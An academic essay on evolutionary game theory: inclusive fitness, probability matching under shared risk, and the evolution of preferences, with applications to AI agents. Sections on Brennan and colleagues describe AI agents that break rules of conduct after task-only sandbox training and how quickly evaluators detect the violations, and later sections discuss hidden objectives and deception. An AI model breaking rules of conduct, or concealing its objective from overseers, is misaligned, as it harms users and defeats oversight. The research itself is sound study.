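Relatedness, r, depends here on z. In groups of two with μ = 0.5, it falls from 1 when nobody leaves to 0.5 when everyone does. Selection reaches equilibrium when about 42 per cent leave, where r is about 0.68. An agent that kept r at 1, its value when nobody leaves, would instead settle on leaving two thirds of the time. We would therefore have to know where selection ends up before we could write down an objective with the right weight. Lehmann and Rousset also give dispersal as a case in which describing individuals as maximisers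 is less appealing, even if a suitable function exists.

### The objective under weak selection

These difficulties largely disappear when selection is weak. Lehmann and colleagues let an adult's number of offspring be proportional to 1 + δπ, where π is its payoff and δ is very small. Policies may still behave very differently, but their payoffs have little effect on reproduction. If a policy's advantage in offspring is one per cent instead of twofold, relatedness on the patch of two rises only from 0.333 to 0.336. This change disappears as δ approaches zero, so fixed weights are accurate enough.

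Weak selection does not remove competition between neighbours, so the objective needs one more number, λ. It compares the harm to an agent's fitness from a small rise in its neighbours' average payoff with the benefit from an equal rise in its own. In the example with N = 2 and m = 0.5, λ is 1/7. For pairs, the objective is

(1 − λ)[(1 − r) × own payoff + r × payoff if both did the same] + λ(1 − r) × (own payoff − neighbour's payoff).

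With r = 1/3 and λ = 1/7, the agent weights its own payoff, the payoff if both did the same, and its advantage over the neighbour in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. Lehmann and colleagues call these self-interest, group interest and local rivalry. In larger groups, the agent again considers every possible number of neighbours doing as it does. Under weak selection, the equilibria for agents with this objective are exactly the uninvadable policies.

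In the proof, everyone else uses policy x, and an agent with this objective considers switching to y. Any neighbours it imagines copying it would use y, and the rest would use x. Members of a rare lineage with policy y meet the same combinations of neighbours with the same probabilities, so the agent ranks alternatives exactly as selection does, whether payoffs are additive, substitutes or complements. The proof doesn't require behaviour to vary continuously, and it covers repeated interactions. According to the published version, the behaviour rules in the model can implement neural networks.

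If neighbours don't compete, λ is 0 and the third part disappears, leaving the Grafen 1979 payoff. Alger and Weibull introduced this payoff into economics in 2013 as the goal of *homo moralis*. They call r its degree of morality, in a narrow, Kantian sense. In the first pair example, the agent doesn't choose 2 because it would do badly if its partner also chose 2, and it gives no weight to its partner's payoff as such.

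Competition between neighbours can cancel much of the effect of relatedness. Suppose that helping a neighbour on the patch of two costs c and gives b. The objective favours helping only when b is more than five times c, because the neighbour's extra offspring compete with the helper's. Relatedness alone, with r at 1/3, would put the threshold at three times c. Hamilton's rule still holds if we measure costs and benefits in fitness after competition, but not if we use the payoffs from the interaction itself. Someone who knew only r and the payoff table would therefore overestimate how much agents help.

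In this model, λ is 1 when payoffs affect survival instead of the number of offspring, so the first two parts of the objective vanish and only rivalry remains. One of the two adults on each patch dies every round, so an adult's chance of survival depends only on how its risk compares with its neighbour's. An agent would give up 1 to make its neighbour lose 3, even though the two are related a third of the time. Selection in the same population can thus favour mildly moral behaviour when payoffs affect offspring and pure rivalry when they affect survival.

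### Do individuals maximise inclusive fitness after all?

Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, find that under weak selection, each individual appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness when all the others do too. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, whose objective they describe as a weighted average of individual fitness, distinct from inclusive fitness.

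The results are compatible because "inclusive fitness" means something different in each. The first candidate above takes the neighbour's behaviour as given and adds r times the neighbour's fitness. Lehmann and Rousset instead build inclusive fitness from average effects, which depend on how often carriers of a policy live beside one another. We can see the difference by applying the regression from the synergy game to a rare policy that chooses 2 where everyone else chooses 1, in the first pair example:

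| Effect of choosing 2 instead of 1 | On self | On partner | Self + 0.5 × partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner keeps choosing 1 | +0.6 | −1 | +0.1 |
| Average effect among carriers and partners | +0.27 | −1.33 | −0.4 |

The average effects include the extra harm when two copies meet, which the regression divides between the actor and the recipient. Their total, −0.4, equals the change in the Grafen 1979 payoff. This kind of inclusive fitness can therefore agree with an objective that gives no weight to the partner's payoff. The simpler formula, which holds the partner's behaviour fixed, instead favours choosing 2.

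Lehmann and Rousset define three measures of fitness and show that an uninvadable policy maximises each of them in the best-response sense. The first is the average fitness of those who carry a gene, and the second is an exact inclusive fitness that credits effects to those who cause them. Both hold under strong selection, but they belong to all carriers of a gene in a class, such as queens or workers. They also depend on who lives beside whom, which depends on earlier generations and is beyond any individual's control. Only the third measure can be assigned to an individual without knowing its genes. It requires weak selection, which lets Lehmann and Rousset neglect the effect of events in earlier generations, and they describe the result as a first-order approximation. Unlike the model of Lehmann and colleagues, theirs allows for classes and for organisms that carry two copies of each gene.

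Wild and West also limit what individuals can maximise to what they control, but in their model an individual's inclusive fitness still includes the effects of average social conditions, such as the usual level of competition. They treat these conditions as a fixed background because a few individuals cannot change them by acting differently. They remove only the effects of neighbours who deviate from the average in the same way as the individual.

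They use this distinction to argue against "folk inclusive fitness", a rival measure proposed by Fromhage and Jennions, which leaves those effects in. Suppose a gene makes its carriers give up c offspring so that their full siblings have b more in total. Siblings' offspring are weighted by one half, so carriers are credited with b/2 for helping. Carriers also receive help worth b/2 on average from siblings with the same gene. Counting both makes altruism appear to be favoured whenever b exceeds c, but it spreads only when b/2 exceeds c.

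Some of the remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "weak selection". For Lehmann and colleagues, it means that payoffs have little effect on reproduction, however much policies differ. In Wild and West's migration model, it means that the new policy differs only slightly from the old one. Wild and West's assumption is enough to find the direction of selection and the points where it could stop, but not to show that individuals at such a point are maximising anything, because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. In the first pair example, an analysis of small changes gives 1 as the candidate under every definition, including the one that makes 1 the worst choice.

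How well the approximation holds under stronger selection depends on the case. According to *Inclusive-fitness logic of cooperative breeding with benefits of natal philopatry*, weak selection allows relatedness alone to describe how unusual behaviour is distributed among neighbours. Its simulations supported its conclusions even when selection was not weak, but they covered only one kind of cooperation, so the results may not hold for others. Levin and Grafen accept that nobody has proved inclusive fitness maximisation in a fully general model, but they defend it as a practical framework for studying how organisms are designed, which does not require it to hold exactly in every case.

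Even under weak selection, the exact match found by Lehmann and colleagues excludes behaviour that changes migration rates, and it assumes that every patch has the same conditions, which leaves out random environments. The weights in the objective also depend on the population. If half of the offspring migrate, the three parts of the objective have weights in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. If only a tenth migrate, r rises to 0.82 and λ to 0.68, and the ratio becomes about 1 to 4.5 to 2.1. Agents shaped by selection in the second population would give much more weight to what happens if everyone acts as they do, and to beating their neighbours, even if they played the same game.

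## What is selected when all copies face the same luck?

The models in the previous sections measure a policy by the expected number of copies it leaves. This works in a very large population if each carrier's luck is independent, because the luck then averages out. It can fail if a random event hits every carrier at once, as a drought hits every plant in a valley. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one disastrous generation can undo many good ones.

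Brennan and colleagues study an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. For instance, an assistant may have to decide whether to send or withhold a sensitive document that a user urgently wants. In their main example, the environment rewards the task action in 80 per cent of generations and the conduct action in the other 20 per cent, and the rewarded action is the same for every copy in a generation. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves the same number of new copies, say two, and the rest leave none.

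A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time and leaves 1.6 copies on average, more than a copy with any other policy. But a lineage of such copies dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct. Its chance of surviving ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

Suppose instead that each copy chooses the task with probability 0.8. A very large lineage then splits 80 to 20 in every generation. It grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 when the environment rewards the task, shrinks to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of its size when the environment rewards conduct, and never dies out. Yet a single copy succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. The table compares several mixtures over ten generations, for a lineage that starts at size 1:

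| Chance of choosing the task | How often a copy succeeds | Expected size after ten generations | Size if exactly eight of the ten reward the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 110 | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 50 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 68% | 22 | 6.9 |
| 70% | 62% | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The expected size of 110 in the first row comes from an 11 per cent chance of 1,024 copies and an 89 per cent chance of none. Over more generations, the expected size keeps growing while the chance that any copies exist approaches zero. So expected size is the wrong measure of which policy will survive.

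### The objective of a lineage

To find the right measure, let p be the frequency with which the environment rewards the task, f the share of copies that choose it, and m the number of copies that a successful copy leaves. If k of the first T generations reward the task, the lineage has grown by a factor of mᵀfᵏ(1 − f)ᵀ⁻ᵏ. The logarithm of this factor, divided by T, is the average growth per generation. As T increases, k/T approaches p, and average growth approaches

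G(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is the expected logarithm of one generation's growth, or *expected log growth*. Its slope, p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is positive when f is below p and negative when f is above it. The lineage therefore grows fastest when f = p, a policy known as *probability matching*. In the example, with natural logarithms, G(0.8) is about 0.193, so the lineage typically grows by about 21 per cent per generation.

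Any other mixture falls short by

G(p) − G(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when f = p. A 70/30 mixture loses about 0.026 per generation, so after 100 generations its lineage will typically be about 8 per cent as large as one with f = p. A 90/10 mixture loses about 0.044 per generation, and the loss grows without limit as the share of copies choosing the task approaches 100 per cent. The number m affects whether a lineage grows or shrinks but not which mixture is best.

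The formula is the same as in a betting problem that John Kelly analysed in 1956. Suppose a gambler repeatedly divides all of their wealth among mutually exclusive outcomes with equal payouts. The gambler does best in the long run by betting on each outcome in proportion to its probability. Betting everything on the most likely outcome gives the highest expected wealth, but eventually leads to ruin.

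### Shared luck and separate luck

If each copy has its own luck, the best policy is instead to always choose the task. Suppose that the environment still rewards the task with probability 0.8, but independently for each copy. A large lineage then multiplies by 2[0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)] in every generation, which is 1.6 if all copies choose the task and 1.36 if they match. After ten generations, the sizes are about 110 and 22, as in the column of expected sizes.

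A single copy faces the same odds in both cases, so we can't predict which policy selection will favour without also knowing whether other copies share its luck. Brennan and colleagues consider cases in between, where a generation's result is common to all copies with some probability and separate for each copy otherwise. The best lineage chooses the task 88 per cent of the time if that probability is one half, and 97 per cent of the time if it is one tenth.

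For AI systems, either case is possible. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that copies of a model may share weights, training infrastructure and computing resources, so one failure can affect many of them. Brennan and colleagues make a similar distinction about evaluation: a platform's rules apply to every copy at once, whereas customers may each judge only the copy that works for them. The platform and the customers can approve of the task action equally often and still favour different policies.

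To stay protected, a population also needs the hedge to exist within each lineage, so that copies inherit the tendency to vary. Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that a population of several lineages grows according to its average behaviour. If 80 per cent of a population always chose the task and 20 per cent always chose conduct, it would grow as fast in the first generation as a population that matched. But only one of the two types would survive that generation, and it would die out the first time the environment rewarded the other action.

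### What is being maximised, and by whom?

The lineage has a fixed objective because its expected log growth depends on its own mixture and the environment, not on which other lineages exist or how common they are. This resembles the first example, in which policies had fixed scores. A lineage that uses matching cannot be invaded by other lineages.

A single copy looks irrational if we judge it by its own expected reward, because it succeeds 68 per cent of the time when it could succeed 80 per cent of the time. People often do something similar, called probability matching, when they guess a series of random events, and *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* lists it among the best-known anomalies in human decision making.

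An objective for single copies does fit, however. Suppose a copy cares about its expected share of the next generation. Its share is proportional to the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number that others leave. If everyone else chooses the task with probability f, the average in a task generation is 2f, so a copy that chooses the task scores 2/(2f) = 1/f. Task generations occur 80 per cent of the time, so choosing the task is worth 0.8/f. Similarly, choosing conduct is worth 0.2/(1 − f). The two are equal only when f = 0.8, so this is the only equilibrium in which all copies use the same mixture. A copy with this goal values success more when most others fail.

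When luck is separate, the average doesn't vary between generations, and the same objective favours always choosing the task. When luck is partly shared, setting the values of the two actions equal gives the equation that Brennan and colleagues derive for the best mixture. The objective therefore passes the matching test in every case. It differs from expected reward because the value of leaving two copies depends on how the others have done. Passing the test doesn't show whether selection would make copies actually value their share of the next generation.

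The economist Arthur Robson had already shown, in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), that in a fixed environment selection favours the type with the most expected offspring. This leads to the standard economic theory of choice under risk, in which people maximise *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. In a random environment, selection favours a type that is less averse to risks that strike individuals separately than to risks that strike everyone together. Its choices violate expected utility theory, and it may even choose a gamble that is worse at every level of outcome. The matching copy does this when it accepts a 68 per cent chance of leaving two copies instead of an 80 per cent chance.

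Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, suggested that Robson's result may explain why people seem less concerned about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. He made this remark in an online discussion and offered no test of it.

In 2011, Brennan and Lo used shared risk to explain probability matching. In their model, which *To maximize or randomize?* restates, individuals live for one period and choose between two actions. Everyone who chooses the same action in a generation has the same number of offspring. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* gives the weather, the food supply and the number of predators as examples of possible sources of this shared risk.

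Shared risk can still be compatible with expected utility. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* considers a population that changes continuously instead of in separate generations. It distinguishes environmental variations, which change birth and death rates, from natural disasters, which suddenly reduce the population. The best policy maximises the sum of two terms, one for each kind of risk, and the term for environmental variations has the expected utility form.

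### Three policies for many situations

An agent usually faces many kinds of situation, and the environment may reward the task action more often in some than in others. The best lineage then takes the action in each kind of situation as often as the environment rewards it there, and never takes it where it is never rewarded. The same objective can therefore produce both strict rules and trade-offs.

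Brennan and colleagues compare three policies in a simulated environment with 144 equally likely situations. Each situation has a value for the task and a value for the rule of conduct, both between 0.25 and 3. When the conduct value is below 2, people reward the task more often the more its value exceeds the conduct value. In the 60 situations where the conduct value is 2 or more, they never reward the task.

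The task-only policy takes the task action everywhere. Since 61 per cent of generations reward conduct, its lineage lasts about 1.6 generations on average.

The fixed-weight policy multiplies the task value and the conduct value by constant weights, and it takes the task action more often as the weighted task value rises relative to the weighted conduct value. Even with the best possible weights, it loses 0.074 in log growth per generation relative to matching. Under this policy, a valuable enough task can outweigh any rule. For example, at a conduct value of 2.5, the policy takes the task action more than half the time once the task value exceeds 3.4, although people never reward it there. Giving the task value no weight avoids this problem but raises the loss to 0.32, because the policy then takes the task action at most half the time, even where people usually reward it.

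The learned policy counts how often the environment has rewarded each action in each situation. If a situation has come up n times and the task action was rewarded in k of them, the agent takes that action with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The learned policy overtakes the fixed-weight policy only after about 1,260 generations. After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, it loses only 0.005 per generation. Even then, it breaks the rule more often than the fixed-weight policy in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task.

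Selection can produce the same counting rule without any learning. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of lineages at every mixture from 0 to 100 per cent, and each lineage never changes its mixture. If eight of the first ten generations reward the task, lineages near 80/20 grow fastest, and copies then choose the task 75 per cent of the time on average. The learned policy gives the same figure, (8 + 1)/(10 + 2). Brennan and colleagues show that the match is exact for any sequence of rewards, because selection reweights the lineages just as Bayes' rule reweights hypotheses.

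This also limits how much growth the population can lose while it adapts. After n generations, the population is at least 1/(n + 1) of the size it would have reached if every member had started with the mixture that turned out best. In the example, it is about 30 per cent of that size after ten generations, well above the guaranteed 9 per cent. But selection can only favour mixtures that are present, so a population without lineages near 80/20 might never reach that mixture.

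### What task-only training undoes

An agent that has learned from people may later train in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer rewards only completing the task. Suppose the agent has met a situation 100 times and people rewarded conduct every time. It now takes the task action about 1 per cent of the time. Each sandbox encounter adds to the count for the task action, so after 100 of them the agent takes that action half of the time.

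Violations become likely long before full reversal. After 100 encounters with people, an evaluator who checks one randomly chosen copy per sandbox encounter has a better than even chance of seeing a violation within 12 sandbox encounters. After 1,000 encounters with people, full reversal takes 1,000 sandbox encounters, but the evaluator is likely to see a violation within 37. The time to reversal grows in proportion to the number of earlier encounters with people, while the time to the first observed violation grows only with the square root of that number. If the evaluator checked 100 copies each time, a violation would be likely within 4 sandbox encounters instead of 37.

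An agent that forgets has much less protection. If its probability of taking the task action moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result after each encounter, seven sandbox encounters will reverse its behaviour, however long it has spent with people. But it also unlearns bad lessons quickly, whereas the counting agent would need 100 encounters with people to offset 100 in a sandbox.

### Experiments with small networks

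Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the environment with 144 situations. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, took the task and conduct values as inputs, and output a probability of taking the task action. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes a network more likely to repeat rewarded actions. Networks of both kinds learned either from only the latest observation or from random samples of their whole history (*replay*).

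All of them spent 20,000 generations in the human environment and then 3,000 in a sandbox, where they met each situation about 21 times. The results below are averages over five runs:

| Learner | Log growth lost per generation before the sandbox | Chance of taking the task action after the sandbox, where people never reward it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 0.0048 | 13% |
| Prediction, with replay | 0.0011 | 12% |
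| Prediction, latest observation only | 0.13 | Over 99% |
| REINFORCE, with replay | 1.1 | At most 0.01% |
| REINFORCE, latest observation only | 1.3 | 100% |

Only the prediction network with replay came close to matching. The REINFORCE networks had access to the same information, since a copy's action and reward show which action the environment favoured. But REINFORCE maximises the expected reward of a single copy, so these networks moved towards always taking whichever action the environment rewarded more often, which is disastrous for a lineage whose copies share the same luck. We therefore can't assume that training on rewards will produce the policy that selection among lineages would favour, even when both use the same rewards.

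Replay preserved whatever the network had learned. The REINFORCE network with replay followed the rule because its history still held far more conduct rewards than task rewards for those situations, about 139 against 21. Before the sandbox, both kinds of network had mostly followed the rule when the conduct value was 2.5. When Brennan and colleagues raised the task value to 6, twice the highest value in training, the prediction networks broke the rule 8 or 9 per cent of the time and the REINFORCE networks 69 or 83 per cent. Runs varied widely around these averages, from under 0.1 to 29 per cent for the prediction networks.

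Brennan and colleagues gave another prediction network an extra input that marked the situations in which people never reward the task. Surprisingly, at a task value of 6, this network broke the rule 43 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the same kind of network without the input.

These networks are very small, and Brennan and colleagues stress that the experiments do not show that language models behave the same way. They propose a language model experiment that varies the training method, the use of replay and the order of the two environments.

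### When matching is not the best policy

Exact matching is the best policy only if copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. If, in the original 80/20 example, copies that choose the task still leave a tenth of the usual number of descendants when the environment rewards conduct, the best share of copies choosing the task rises from 80 to 89 per cent. If they leave a fifth or more, the best policy is always to choose the task. This seriously limits how well the result applies to AI, because a developer can often restart a failed system from stored weights.

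The best mixture moves the other way if the copies that choose conduct are the ones that still leave some offspring when the environment rewards the other choice. If they leave half the usual number in generations that reward the task, the best share choosing the task is 60 per cent. If the environment rewarded the task no more than half of the time, always choosing conduct would be best. An agent that learned the frequencies in such an environment could follow that rule without exception and still abandon it if the evidence changed.

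The size of a lineage also affects its survival. If a lineage has ten copies that each choose the task with probability 0.8, there is an 11 per cent chance that all ten choose it. One generation in five rewards conduct, so the lineage has about a 2 per cent chance of dying out in any given generation. This cannot happen in the model, where the lineage is assumed to be so large that exactly 80 per cent of its copies choose the task.

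Matching is also risky if one violation can end a deployment, for example because a regulator shuts it down. Suppose the learned policy starts with no experience of a situation in which people never reward the task. Over 139 encounters, an evaluator who checks one copy each time would see 4.5 violations on average, with a 0.7 per cent chance of seeing none. A built-in prohibition would prevent all of them. But if people rewarded the task 5 per cent of the time, and copies that took the wrong action left no descendants, a lineage with the prohibition would last 20 encounters on average.

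## Does selection favour agents that value what they are selected for?

In the previous sections, selection acted directly on policies, and an objective was a way of describing the policies that survived. But selection can also act on objectives. Evolution gives an animal appetites, or a developer gives an AI agent a reward function, and the agent then works out how to behave by learning or reasoning. If learning works well, such an agent really does maximise a fixed objective. The question is whether the objectives that survive are the same as fitness.

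Economists study this question with the *indirect evolutionary approach*. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) credits the approach to Güth and Yaari (1992) and its name to Güth (1995). In this approach, each agent has an objective, which economists call its preferences, and agents who meet play a Nash equilibrium given their objectives. Their payoffs then determine how common each objective becomes, whether or not the agents care about payoffs.

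If other agents behave the same way whatever an agent's objective is, the best objective for earning payoffs is payoff itself, since an agent with any other objective will sometimes pass up a higher payoff. But other agents may behave differently depending on the agent's objective, in which case payoff may not be the best objective.

### Two firms

Suppose two firms make the same product. If one produces x and the other produces y, the price is 1 − x − y, so the first firm earns (1 − x − y)x. Let profit be fitness. A firm that cares only about profit produces (1 − y)/2 when its rival produces y. Two such firms produce 1/3 each and earn 1/9 each, or about 0.111.

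Now suppose that one firm's only aim is to produce exactly 0.5. A profit-maximising rival that knows this will cut its own output to 0.25. A rival that does not know it, and expects an ordinary firm, will produce 1/3 as usual:

| Meeting | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Two profit maximisers | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| Committed firm, visible aim, against a profit maximiser | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.063 |
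| Committed firm, hidden aim, against a profit maximiser | 0.5 and 0.333 | 0.083 and 0.056 |
| Two committed firms | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

A firm committed to high output makes more profit than one that tries to maximise profit if its rival can see its aim, because the rival then produces less. If the rival can't see the aim, it doesn't cut its output, and the committed firm's extra output lowers the price too much to be worthwhile.

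Two committed firms drive the price to zero, so their aim cannot take over the population. If firms meet at random and all aims are visible, committed firms spread until they make up two elevenths (about 18 per cent) of the population. Every firm then earns 0.102, less than when all firms maximised profit.

A less rigid objective can take over. Suppose that a firm maximises its profit plus a bonus of k for each unit it produces, as if it valued size for its own sake. If its rival has a bonus of j and both can see each other's objective, the firm's profit at the Nash equilibrium is

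(1 − k − j)(1 + 2k − j)/9.

Against a rival with bonus j, the most profitable bonus is (1 − j)/4. Against a profit maximiser (j = 0), this is 1/4, which gives the outputs in the table, 0.5 and 0.25. A bonus of 1/5 is the only one that is the best reply to itself, and no other bonus can invade once every firm has it. If new objectives differ only slightly from existing ones, a population of profit maximisers will evolve towards this bonus. Each firm then produces 0.4 and earns 0.08, and a rare firm that cared only about profit would earn even less, 0.071.

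Selection in this example does produce agents with one fixed objective. But the objective isn't fitness, and everyone's fitness falls while it spreads.

### Why small distortions pay

The two-firm result generalises. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoff, some degree of distortion benefits the player. They attribute this benefit to the distortion's effect on how opponents play. Selection for higher payoffs will therefore not remove such distortions, and the population will not converge to payoff-maximising behaviour.

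The example shows why the benefit is so common. If a firm with a bonus k competes with a profit maximiser that can't see the bonus, the firm produces too much and loses k²/4. This loss is tiny for small k, because slight changes in output barely affect profit when it is near its maximum. If the rival can see the bonus, it cuts its output by k/3, which gives the firm a benefit proportional to k. The firm's net gain is then k/9 − 2k²/9, so any bonus below 1/2 is better than none.

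The benefit disappears if partners have no reason to respond. In the additive helping game, a partner who cares only about its own payoff never helps, whatever it knows about the other player. A player who visibly wants to help such a partner only lowers its own payoff by helping.

Distortions can also make everyone better off. Suppose two partners work on a project, and a partner who puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns x + xy − 1.5x². Each partner's effort makes the other's more productive, so these efforts are strategic complements, whereas the firms' outputs were substitutes. Payoff maximisers put in 0.5 each and earn 0.375. If we again add a visible bonus for each unit of effort, the uninvadable bonus is again 1/5. The partners then put in 0.6 each and earn 0.42, because each partner's visible eagerness encourages the other to work harder. The same taste for doing more therefore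 survives in both games, even though it harms the firms and helps the partners.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* examines which objectives will be present in the long run. It follows how the whole distribution of preferences changes over time, instead of only testing whether a given population is stable, and argues that making predictions requires a truly dynamic model.

### When nobody can see the objective

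If objectives are hidden and firms meet at random, a rare firm with a new objective can't influence its rivals, since they respond only to what firms usually do. In a population where everyone has a bonus of 1/5, each firm produces 0.4 and earns 0.08. A rare profit maximiser would produce 0.3 and earn 0.09, so it would spread. In this case selection favours profit as an objective, and it can stop only when each firm's output is the most profitable response to its rivals' output.

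Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, describe it as a common conclusion in the literature that selection *weakly* favours maximising one's own payoff when matching is random and preferences are hidden, citing Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) among others. The word "weakly" matters because selection can't distinguish between objectives that lead to the same behaviour. For example, in a population where everyone produces one third, a firm whose only aim is to produce exactly one third does as well as a profit maximiser.

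A profit maximiser and a firm that always produces 1/3 would behave differently if conditions changed. If demand rises so that the price is 2 − x − y, profit maximisers produce 2/3 each and earn 0.444, while a rare firm that still produces 1/3 earns 0.333. A fixed habit is enough if conditions never vary, but selection is more likely to favour an objective close to fitness if agents face varied conditions and must work out what to do in each.

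Hidden objectives have this effect only if matching is also random. If copies meet more often than they would by chance, selection favours agents who behave like *homo moralis*, the partly Kantian agent of the earlier sections. With r = 0.5, the two firms would produce 2/7 each and earn about 0.122 each.

Even a small chance that rivals see an agent's objective can make selection favour an objective that differs from fitness. Suppose that a profit-maximising rival sees a firm's bonus one time in ten, that both firms know when this happens, and that the rival produces 1/3 otherwise. The most profitable bonus is then about 0.022, compared with 0.25 when the rival always sees it. This agrees with the finding of Heifetz and colleagues that payoff maximisation need not prevail when opponents observe preferences imperfectly, although a distortion this small would be hard to detect.

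### Secret handshakes and deception

The bonus of 1/5 was uninvadable only because the alternatives were other bonuses. If every conceivable objective can arise and all objectives are visible, an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can invade it. Such an agent is willing to produce any quantity, so it could produce 0.4 when it meets a firm with the bonus, and both would earn 0.08. When it meets another indifferent agent, it could produce 0.25, and both would earn 0.125. Indifferent agents that behaved this way would spread.

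*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) compares this ability to recognise one's own kind to a secret handshake. It concludes that when players can observe each other's preferences perfectly, a population can be stable only if its outcomes are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no change would make one player better off without making another worse off. These outcomes need not be Nash equilibria of the game with the original payoffs. If the two firms produce the same amount, the only efficient outcome is 0.25 each, though a profit maximiser would want to produce more.

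This result describes the agents' behaviour and reveals little about their objectives. The indifferent agent's objective is a constant, which every action maximises, so it doesn't explain why the agent produces 0.4 in one meeting and 0.25 in another. Selection has favoured the convention the agents follow, which the constant objective permits but doesn't require.

An objective can also matter because it changes which equilibrium agents reach. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) compares selfish learners with learners that follow a less selfish rule called FMTL. In every example, two selfish players could also sustain the payoffs that two FMTL learners reach. However, FMTL makes learners more likely to reach a fair and efficient equilibrium.

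Ao and Wu recount a debate that began in 1987, when Robert Frank proposed that a conscience can serve as a commitment device if others can tell, at least imperfectly, who has one. Frank recognised that selfish people might copy the signs of trustworthiness. Robson and Samuelson argued in 2011 that if signals evolve too, successful ones attract mimics and lose their value, which may lead to an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics.

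*Coevolution of deception and preferences* therefore lets the abilities to detect and fake preferences evolve along with the preferences themselves. It finds that, in general, only efficient outcomes can be stable, and that they are stable if and only if the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deceiving a naive opponent. In the two-firm example, a firm that secretly deviated from 0.25 would do best by producing 0.375, which would earn it 0.141 instead of 0.125. The efficient outcome would therefore be stable only if the effective cost of deception were more than about 0.016.

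When agents can choose their partners, selfish preferences can fail to prevail, and so can preferences for the highest joint payoff. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows this with a model in which a stable outcome includes both who pairs with whom and how they play.

Software agents might be able to literally read an opponent's objective. Ao and Wu cite work by Tennenholtz (2004) in which players submit programs that can inspect each other. Such inspection can sustain cooperation even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But a trained network's weights are much harder to interpret than a short program, so inspecting an AI agent doesn't necessarily reveal its objective.

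### Giving agents fitness as a reward

Developers can stop objectives from evolving by writing fitness into the reward. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method for this called Evolution via Evolutionary Reward. They argued that when many agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do, so the reward functions that evolution favours keep changing and have no clear fixed point. In a simulation, however, a designer can impose a reward that never changes, which they described as "given by God".

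At each time step, an agent receives one point for every living agent that has all of its genes, including itself, and a fraction of a point for every living agent that shares only some of them. For example, an agent with four living copies of itself receives five points per step. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for all the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less.

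In the simpler of two simulated worlds, five families of agents moved around a grid, collected food, reproduced and attacked one another. Each agent had a single gene, which it passed on unchanged, so any two agents were either complete copies or unrelated. Their behaviour passed through four phases during training. At first the agents attacked everyone they met. Then they became good enough at finding food to reproduce, so relatives met more often and violence between them increased. Next they learned to recognise and spare their kin. In the final phase, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on part of their food. Life spans shortened, but the population grew.

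Agents in a second world reproduced sexually and had 32 genes each, so two agents could be related to 33 different degrees. Training in this world also improved the survival of the founders' genes.

These agents valued something close to what natural selection would have favoured, but selection did not give them that objective. Their policies were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and were not encoded in their genes. Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with an evolutionary algorithm in the simpler world. When they put the best two families from each method together, the families trained by the evolutionary algorithm quickly died out. The evolutionary algorithm also scored policies by how many family members they left, so the experiment mainly compares two ways of searching for good policies.

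Fitness is not always the easiest reward to learn from, either. An animal that felt pleasure only when it had grandchildren would have little chance to learn how to find food. Abrantes and colleagues define the best reward as the one that produces the fittest learner, and acknowledge that theirs may not be the best. The four phases above came from agents trained on a denser version of the reward, which gives more frequent feedback. So an agent's objective may differ from fitness because the different objective helps the agent learn, even if no other agent can see that objective.

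### Rewards weighted by similarity

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave agents a reward closer to the inclusive fitness payoff. Each agent has a genotype, which is a list of numbers, and its similarity to another agent is the fraction of positions at which their lists agree. For instance, agents with genotypes 1111 and 1110 have a similarity of 3/4. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by their similarity.

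In one experiment, 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six zeros and ones, repeatedly played prisoner's dilemmas with one another. The agents could not see their opponents' genotypes, but they could recognise each opponent and learned separately how to treat it. They learned to help when their similarity to an opponent exceeded c/b, the cost of helping divided by the benefit. Without the added term in their rewards, they never helped.

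Rosseau and colleagues present this as a match with Hamilton's rule, but similarity differs from relatedness. In this population, two agents picked at random agree at half of their positions on average, so their similarity is 0.5 but their relatedness is 0. If h is similarity, relatedness is 2h − 1, because only agreement beyond the average affects which genes become more common. This is the diluting effect that Hamilton described.

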